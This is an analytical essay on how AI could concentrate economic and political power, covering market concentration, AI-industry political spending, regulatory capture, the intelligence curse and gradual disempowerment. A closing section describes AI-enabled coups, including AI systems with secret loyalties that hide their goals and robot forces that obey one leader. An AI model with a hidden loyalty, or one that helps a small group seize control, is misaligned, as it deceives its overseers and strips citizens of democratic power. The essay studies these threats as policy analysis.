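In September 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicted that a few companies would dominate the frontier while many competed to supply models just behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then clearly ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described a very different market, in which sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. When users compared answers, the top-ranked model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked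 one. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Customers benefited from this. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years, while the Chinese company DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. In this market the index fell from 4,558 to about 2,090. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls that "moderately concentrated", but since 2023 the American authorities have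 counted anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu looks at usage across a dozen providers and gets only about 1,150, so the result depends heavily on how the market is defined.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down. The best ones are now Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. *Memory Scarcity* expects the cost of matching the previous frontier to fall toward a few million dollars. In that scenario, open models do most of the routine coding and drafting, and users pay for frontier models only for their hardest work. Most of the gains from ordinary AI would then go to its users. However, if AI starts to speed up AI research, being a few months behind could matter much more than it does now.

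Low prices today don't guarantee competition later. If every company charges only what its model costs to run, none of them recovers the cost of training. As training costs rise from $1.5 billion toward $18 billion, the weaker companies may have to merge or leave the market. Newcomers can catch up, as xAI did, but xAI's owner was one of the richest people in the world.

Korinek and Vipra explain that if an AGI model can do any mental work, the market for such models is potentially the whole economy, and whoever dominates it would have far more power than a large market share usually brings.

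### What competition law can reach

Competition authorities can block mergers, forbid some exclusive deals, and stop a dominant cloud company from shutting out rivals to its own AI models. European authorities have already named computing power, cloud services, data and switching costs as possible sources of customer lock-in, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). But becoming dominant through a better product is generally legal. If one company reached AGI first because its researchers were better, competition authorities might be able to do little until it abused its position.

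The law also has trouble with the physical inputs to AI. Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain:

| Stage | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production (by country) | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
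| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

The industry is most concentrated in the parts that get the least public attention. Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach these parts because foreign companies or states control them. That is slightly too strong, since American and European authorities do act against foreign companies whose conduct affects their own markets. But only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and breaking it up wouldn't create a second company that knows how to build them.

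A high score doesn't prove that a company is abusing its power, either. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who warns that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers. These inputs make up a small part of the final cost, so a higher price for one of them would hardly affect AI companies, but losing the supply would harm them greatly. Governments can cut off the supply with export controls, so states hold much of the leverage. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

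### How money becomes influence

The most visible methods are lobbying and campaign spending. After the 2024 election, AI companies joined other industries in donating to Donald Trump's inauguration, and Campaign Legal Center thinks the industry's early spending on the new administration brought clear "returns" in policy. Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Democratic and Republican states. In March 2026 the White House released a national AI framework that also focused on overriding state rules. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reported that 26 per cent of voters felt positive about AI and 46 per cent negative.

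The timing doesn't show that donors' money made the difference. It is consistent with donors having bought the policy, but also with the administration already thinking that state laws would slow America down in a race with China.

Companies can also gain influence without paying any politician. A legislator who wants to know what an unreleased model can do mostly has to ask the company that built it. Governments also come to depend on their suppliers. Palantir, for example, builds custom AI platforms for government agencies, including in defence. An agency that has reorganised its work around one company's system will find it expensive to switch and awkward to punish the company. But the company also depends on the government, which is a very large customer and can change the law.

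### Who gets their way in Washington

The best-known evidence on money and American policy comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they studied 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 for which a national survey had asked people whether they were in favour. They estimated support for each proposal among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. Then they checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

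Average citizens' views predicted policy when considered alone, but their effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups. The effects of those two groups' views remained large. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did.

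Critics point out that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found majorities of the two groups on opposite sides in only 185 cases. The affluent got their way in 53 per cent of these and the middle in 47 per cent, a gap too small to suggest an oligarchy. Gilens has replied that comparing majorities is too crude a test, because it counts a policy with 51 per cent support in one group and 90 per cent in the other as agreement, even though support is much broader in one group.

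The study has other limits. All its measures together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of roughly $146,000 in 2012, so the study measured the views of well-paid professionals more than those of billionaires. It also can't show that money was the reason for affluent people's influence, because they also vote more, know more officials, and have more in common with them.

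Studies of campaign donations are even less supportive. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also noted that companies give very little compared with what government decisions are worth to them. If such small donations could buy favourable laws, companies should be donating much more.

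The AI industry's political spending is also puzzlingly small. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in donations to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps the companies think politics is a poor investment, but they could spend a hundred times as much if they changed their minds.

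### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the midterms, the first large test of the AI industry's political influence, most of the money went through super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main industry network was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

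The side that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The larger figure includes spending by groups that campaign against AI companies' power. All outside groups together spent $3.69 billion on that year's Senate and House races, according to *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026), so the two sides accounted for only about 2 per cent of the total.

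The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may therefore have gained little in policy, though Bores's defeat may still have convinced other legislators that writing such a law is risky.

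After that, the industry network became cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the network entered, all of which it lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the South Carolina race.

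Groups on the other side did much better. Tomorrow Together, for example, won all six races in which it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). But most of the candidates it opposed were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Public First's record is more informative because it supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats it supported won while most of the Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered far more than AI-related spending.

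Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records that the magazine rated as favourable to AI. Without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records, we can't tell whether those records hurt the candidates who lost.

The industry's clearest defeat came in local votes on data centres, where it lost 40 of 41 ballot measures. No candidates were on these ballots, so the national swing to the Democrats is a less likely explanation. But people were voting about noise, electricity bills and land in their own area, and it's harder to organise voters around who controls an AI model.

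These results count against the simple claim that money decides elections, which was already doubtful. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have no persuasive effect on average in American general elections. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

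The results are weaker evidence about a subtler claim, that politicians defer to wealthy groups to avoid becoming their targets. The model for this is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which in 2026 boasted of backing winners in about 92 per cent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups back safe winners to reward loyalty and to look unbeatable, and that much of their leverage in Congress comes from fear. If so, public losses weaken that leverage. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry now, and thinks strong legislation has become much more likely.

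The donors seem to have noticed that their political spending isn't working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told his staff before the election that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

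The new Congress will be a better test of AI companies' political influence than the election was, because voters were paying attention to AI in November but won't follow every amendment to a bill next spring. If strong rules pass over the companies' objections, profits and political influence reinforce each other less than many advocates of regulation fear. The election will have mattered less than it seemed if committees weaken the rules.

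### Regulation as a route to influence

If the companies are instead very good at getting what they want from governments, they can probably get it from regulators too. This is a problem for the case for regulation, because the more easily companies can use money to shape policy, the less reason there is to expect policy to restrain them.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can give an industry favours that no company can secure for itself: subsidies, barriers to newcomers, limits on substitutes and fixed prices. A few large companies each gain a lot from these favours, so it's worth their while to organise and pay for them. The cost to each customer is too small to be worth fighting over, or even learning about.

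He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, especially where freight travelled short distances and trucks could compete, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. The limits tended to be lower where railways faced more competition from trucks and higher where more farms had trucks.

Requiring licences for AI could keep newcomers out, and restrictions on open-weight models could hold back the most important substitute for the leading companies' products. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and critics said he wanted to keep out later competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Leading the Future also believes that regulation entrenches incumbents,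 even though its largest donors include the president of OpenAI.

Capture can also weaken rules. A month after Altman's testimony, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act so that general-purpose systems like its own wouldn't automatically count as high-risk. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture", where an industry weakens rules instead of using them against rivals. A lenient national law that replaces stricter state laws could be another example. Both of the main AI campaign networks have money from people at leading AI companies, so almost any federal law that passes will have had some AI company's money behind it. That alone doesn't show capture, because a company can sincerely think a rule is good for the public and also expect to profit from it.

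One reply from defenders of regulation is to apply rules only to the biggest developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. If compliance costs such a company $10 million a year, that's less than 1 per cent of the price of one frontier training run, so it seems unlikely to keep out anyone who could afford the run.

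Exemptions for small companies don't fully answer the objection that regulation favors large ones. As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed limit on computation covers smaller and smaller developers unless it is updated, and each update gives companies another chance to lobby. A long wait for approval can hurt a newcomer much more than a fee. Developers of any size may also find it impossible to monitor or withdraw a model after release, as some rules would require, if its weights are open. This could be a serious problem because open-weight models do a lot to keep prices down.

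Another reply is to make rules in the open, with published drafts, public comments and records of meetings. This helps outsiders catch favours for particular companies, but outsiders also have to take part. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that businesses had sent more than half of the comments it studied on American federal rules, and that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted.

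Regulators could also have their own money, computing power and experts, so that they don't have to rely on AI companies to tell them what a model can do. This would be expensive, since the companies can pay researchers far more than governments usually do. The regulator's budget would also still come from politicians, whom the companies can lobby. But a legislature can fund an agency for several years at a time and forbid senior officials, for some time after they leave, from working for the companies they regulated.

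## What people lose when their work is no longer needed

Ordinary people can't match an AI company's lobbying budget, but governments and companies have other reasons to care what the public wants. If nurses or dockers strike, hospitals and ports stop. Workers pay much of the tax that funds governments. Soldiers, police officers and clerks carry out a government's decisions, and if enough of them refuse, the government can't act. AGI could remove the need for ordinary people's work, taxes and service, and many people who worry about AGI think that rights rest partly on that need.

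Losing both a wage and leverage would be worse than losing a wage alone, because a person without leverage can ask for compensation but can't demand it.

### The intelligence curse

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AGI to have a similar effect on countries that are now rich and free.

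Most governments today raise money by taxing people and the companies that employ them. They collect more when citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, so schools, roads and honest courts partly pay for themselves. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms offer free meals and laundry because they badly need programmers who could go to a competitor.

Then AI does the work more cheaply. Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay them off, and eventually replace most managers too. Income moves to whoever owns the AI systems, chips, energy and land, and governments come to depend on taxes on those owners. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue for the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. Drago and Laine suggest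 that if rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of oil states, the curse has begun.

Once people's work is no longer needed, spending on them no longer brings in revenue. A government can let its schools decay without becoming any poorer. It may also feel that it can't afford to be generous, because a rival state that gives its people nothing can spend more on data centres and weapons. People without incomes have few ways to make either government change its policy.

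Teachers and nurses might lose their work too. Imas expects people to keep paying for human involvement even when machines could do the job. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but point out that somebody still has to fund the school.

The pressure from rival states may be weaker than Drago and Laine suggest. Suppose two countries with equally large economies could each grow by 30 per cent a year by reinvesting everything their machines produce, and one of them gives 5 per cent of its output to its citizens instead. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, that country grows by 28.5 per cent a year. Its rival's economy will be about 26 per cent larger than its own after twenty years and 79 per cent larger after fifty. That gap could decide a long arms race, but the generous country would have decades to negotiate with its rival.

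Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they think incentives usually win in the end. One of their examples is the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and power became less centralised. The example is suggestive, but armies of ordinary men with iron weapons also served some very unequal states, including the Roman Empire.

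### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose a broader hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling. People steer all three deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. All three also need people to function, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even when nobody is steering. AI can weaken both kinds of influence.

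Companies need people as workers and customers, so they have to pay wages and make things that wage earners want. As AI takes over the work, wages buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and more of it goes to other companies, governments and wealthy owners. People also hand over decisions to AI. A manager who checks every choice an AI purchasing system makes will be slower than a competitor who doesn't, so managers gradually stop checking.

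Culture has depended on people too, because someone had to write each song or political slogan and someone else had to like it enough to pass it on. Ideas that badly harmed their believers tended to die out. AI systems can produce and circulate material with little human involvement and adapt it to each reader faster than communities learn to resist it. They may also become many people's main companions.

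A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, and uses AI for administration and security, needs little cooperation from the public. It might be very efficient and still hold elections. But voters and even ministers might understand less and less of what it does, and it would face very few consequences for ignoring them.

People usually deal with trouble in the economy, government or culture by using one of the others. If the economy leaves them poor, they vote for redistribution, and if the government oppresses them, they stop work or spread the news. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these defences would weaken together. A strike doesn't stop anything if nobody needs the strikers' work. Companies that earn most of the income can lobby against redistribution, and a government that depends on their taxes has good reason to listen. Persuasive AI-written media can also make it harder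 for voters to agree on what is wrong.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people notice when they are losing ground and organise against it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. American voters' rejection of data centres in November's local ballots fits his view better than it fits the idea that people will become irrelevant without resisting.

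But most of those voters still had employers who needed them. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline unlikely, but resistance could still fail if it came after people had lost the means of putting pressure on anyone.

### The evidence from oil states

No country depends on AI for its income yet, so the best available test is countries that depend on oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, controlling for factors including income, religion and each country's earlier level of democracy. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale.

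The damage was greater in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that after discovering a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year, a country of twenty million people loses 0.93 points within five years if income per person was $800, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross also tested whether oil weakens democracy because governments with oil money can tax people less, and people who pay little tax may demand less of a say. When he added taxes to the model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent, so taxation seems to explain a fairly small part of the effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not have the same antidemocratic effect. Farming needs far more workers than drilling, so we'd expect this if rulers listen to people whose labour they need. However, farming also brings less money directly to the government, and that could equally be the reason.

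Oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo therefore controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign of a resource curse. Ross's early result was open to this criticism, since he had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used the same kind of control.

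Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The effect of oil remained when Andersen and Ross controlled for fixed differences between countries.

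In the oil states, the harm to democracy appeared once the money reached the government, which is a problem for anyone who wants governments to take a large share of AI profits. The AI companies' power is a reason not to leave all the money with them, but a dictator with a large income from AI could be very hard to remove.

Scholars still disagree about how generally oil wealth harms democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites a statistical review of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner 2021) argues that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa have been mistaken for a global law. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning which found that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson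 and Schmoll) finds that Guyana's recent oil boom hasn't transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) studied 12 countries whose oil discoveries had peaked, comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no such oil shock. Democracy scores ended up 8 per cent lower on average, but India and Colombia, which were already very democratic, showed no significant change.

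Norway is the most encouraging case. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and an active press, before it found oil. By 2025 its state investment fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. But many of the countries likely to earn the most from AGI are rich democracies, so they resemble Norway more than Angola.

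A better reason for caution about Norway's example is that the country still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes on their wages and serve in the army. Fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. Norway's success shows that good institutions can manage a very large windfall while citizens keep their ordinary leverage. No oil state has tested what happens when citizens lose that leverage, because they all still need workers, soldiers and officials.

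### Whether leverage created democracy

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which made Oman's rulers, but not Equatorial Guinea's, feel they had to win people over.

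In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put the threat of revolt at the centre of their theory of democracy. When the poor are angry and organised, rulers can offer them money to go home, but everyone knows the rulers can stop paying once the crowds have gone. Giving poor people the vote is a more believable promise, because it lets them influence taxes later, when they may no longer be able to threaten a revolution. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, for instance, followed a wave of riots.

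Others emphasise war, because governments that needed mass armies had to offer conscripts something in return. Several countries widened the vote during or just after the First World War.

Other explanations for the spread of democracy give the masses a smaller role. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to provide public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued that newly rich groups demanded representation to protect their property from the old ruling class. In modernisation theory, the main causes are rising incomes and education. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between rich and poor in just over half of them. So popular pressure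 was probably important, but democracy has often arrived without much of it.

Being needed for work was never enough by itself to secure people's rights. Slaves and serfs had hardly any, even though their masters depended on their work. Workers gained more when they could also leave, organise or fight.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor have leverage because they can revolt, and unemployed people can revolt too. Cheap AI labour would not remove that leverage unless AI also made revolt hopeless, for example by replacing the soldiers and police who might otherwise change sides. Drago and Laine expect AI to make revolt hopeless through better surveillance and autonomous drones, so they doubt that other autocracies could follow Oman's path. In Ansell and Samuels's account, democracy might survive the poor losing their leverage as long as many separate wealthy groups still needed protection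 from the state, but that condition would not be met if a handful of people owned nearly everything.

### Why support might continue anyway

Rich countries already support millions of people whose work is worth little to employers. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. If governments spent money only on people who brought in revenue, they would have stopped supporting most pensioners long ago.

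Public support for pensioners is good evidence against the crudest version of the intelligence curse, in which help ends as soon as people stop being productive. But pensioners have advantages that everyone might lack after AGI. They paid into the system for decades, and the workers who now pay for them expect to grow old themselves. The treatment of people who have never been able to work is more worrying, because voters support them but not especially generously. In the United States in 2026, a disabled person with no work record can get at most $994 a month in federal Supplemental Security Income, roughly half of the average retired worker's Social Security pension.

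Existing transfers are a good guide only if the people who pay still identify with the people who receive, or if the recipients can outvote them. After AGI, a few owners might be paying for everyone else and never expect to need help themselves. But they could also be so rich that they would hardly notice the cost.

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier has objected that laws and elections don't just give the owners of capital whatever they want. Legislatures can tax owners, break up their companies and decide what counts as property. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a billionaire's, and if most people lost their jobs, they would form an enormous voting bloc with an obvious common interest. Evidence that campaign advertising rarely changes votes in general elections also suggests that owners couldn't defeat this bloc just by spending money on campaigns.

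This reply holds only if elections remain fair and officials enforce laws that the owners dislike. Voters must also be able to find out what is going on, which Kulveit and colleagues think AI could make harder. Where these conditions hold, the vote may be worth more than the ability to strike. But people with leverage have so far helped to maintain these conditions, for instance by protesting in large numbers when a government tries to ignore an election result.

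Trammell and Ho also suggest that transfers could last even if the people receiving them had no leverage. At present, a rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system funded by other people's taxes, so each taxpayer has reason to pay as long as the rest do. This arrangement doesn't require the money to go to productive people, and it could in principle continue indefinitely.

But many other arrangements could be just as stable, including one in which the owners enforce each other's property rights and give nothing to anyone else. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock, or a renegotiation among the wealthy, could upset an arrangement that relied only on the owners' cooperation. Transfers can last only if owners can neither agree on a cheaper bargain nor move their assets somewhere that offers one. This is more plausible for the first few years after AGI than for centuries.

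### Acting while people still have leverage

Governments have a reason not to wait, because people may lose the leverage to win a later fight over redistribution as their economic importance declines. Trammell and Ho similarly advise using the available options before fewer of them are "politically and socially feasible". If the only concern were that a few people would become far too rich, the public could wait for the facts and tax them later, much as betterthanrandom expects.

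For now, people in rich democracies still have most of their leverage. Companies and governments couldn't function for a week without human staff.

Acting while workers still have leverage only helps if the results last after that leverage is gone. Powerful workers can easily get a law passed that promises everyone a monthly payment, but a government can just as easily repeal it once they lose that power, which is the problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe. This is a reason to prefer measures that leave people with some power they can use later, such as secure voting rights, independent courts or direct control over some of the capital.

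It also makes the rules hard to write. Legislators don't yet know what an economy with AGI will look like, so they will probably get some things wrong. If the rules are easy to change, future owners of AGI may be able to remove them, but if they are hard to change, everyone may have to live with the mistakes.

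## How a small group could take control of a state

People could lose their leverage gradually, without anyone planning it, but AI could also help one person or a small group take over a government outright. A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people who already hold some of it. The plotters are usually soldiers, but an elected leader can also stage a coup by defying the legal limits on their office.

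In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would make coups possible even in established democracies, where they have been very rare. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. Today's models may be getting close to that level in hacking, but no robot can yet do a soldier's job.

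### Why taking power needs many people

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he hadn't obeyed. The lawmakers voted to lift martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

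A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, as long as the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explained this in *Seizing Power* (2014) by treating a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. In a mature democracy, nearly everyone expects others to stay loyal to the constitution, so hardly anyone attempts a coup.

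Machines that obey one person can act together without having to predict what the others will do. If robots made up even a modest part of an army, whoever commanded them might have the equivalent of a few battalions without having to persuade any soldiers. After taking power, the new ruler could use AI to do the work of officials who resigned and workers who went on strike.

The ruler could eventually replace his own allies too. Anyone he asks for help could foresee this, and he can't credibly promise to keep sharing power once he no longer needs them. This should make accomplices harder to recruit, but he would also need far fewer of them.

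### How one person could end up commanding the machines

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that an institution openly builds its AI systems to obey its leader. This doesn't require a plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. In another, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put presidential orders first and only minimally check whether an order is legal.

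Davidson and colleagues expect public scrutiny to have the opposite effect, especially in the armed forces. But it is hard to write the right rule for when a machine should refuse an order. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is lawful, someone must have decided in advance whose judgment the machine should follow. A robot army could lose a war if it refuses doubtful orders too readily, or carry out a coup if it refuses them too rarely. Militaries currently avoid the problem by making human operators responsible for obeying the law, which won't work once there are no operators.

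An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but really serves someone else. The most likely culprit is a senior person at the company that makes the system. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. So many people work on a major model that somebody would probably notice a secret loyalty, but that protection would weaken once AI had replaced most of them. Detection methods will also improve, so secret loyalties won't necessarily become harder to find. That depends largely on whether outside auditors have AI as good as the company's and enough access to use it.

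Exclusive access means a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. This could be dangerous even if the armed forces bought no robots, because the AI could design new weapons or plan a political campaign against the courts. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. They will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer, for good safety reasons, but their chief executives and some government officials can demand full access.

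The report estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion AI workers, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes AI that uses computation as efficiently as the human brain, which may not happen by 2030. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the company would have 1 to 10 million workers that never talk to journalists. For comparison, the American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty.

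Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. The report illustrates this with an imaginary American project that merges all frontier AI development under one director for national security. The director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then builds secret loyalty to himself into the systems that the project supplies to the military, and uses them to depose the president. He could do this only because the government had first put all frontier AI development under one person.

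### What the probability estimates are worth

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter. It gives about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment. Someone who gave each assumption an even chance of being true would put the chance of reaching that outcome with aligned superintelligence at about 6 per cent.

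According to nonplus, most of that risk comes from heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the government would probably notice the company's growing power and could stop it.

These numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Such a model can keep a set of guesses consistent, but it can't turn them into evidence. nonplus gives wide ranges, and nobody has a track record of predicting events like these, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 23 per cent and, say, 10 or 40. The claim that heads of government are more dangerous than company leaders is somewhat better supported, because governments have armies and police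 and companies mostly don't, which anyone can check.

The estimate also covers more than coups, since a dictator whose country wins the race to superintelligence doesn't need to overthrow anyone at home. The remaining 77 per cent includes some bad outcomes too, such as futures in which thirty or a hundred people are in control.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey, which asked 272 experts a vaguer question. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers, over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the harm from 24 AI risks over the following five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse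 or authoritarian lock-in".

| Power centralisation in the Delphi study | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity if current practices continue | 3.47 out of 5 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue | 18% |
| Chance with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk | 11% |
| Experts naming it among their top three concerns | 23.5% |

Power centralisation was one of only five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with those efforts. The experts considered it unusually hard to reduce, and one said this was because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

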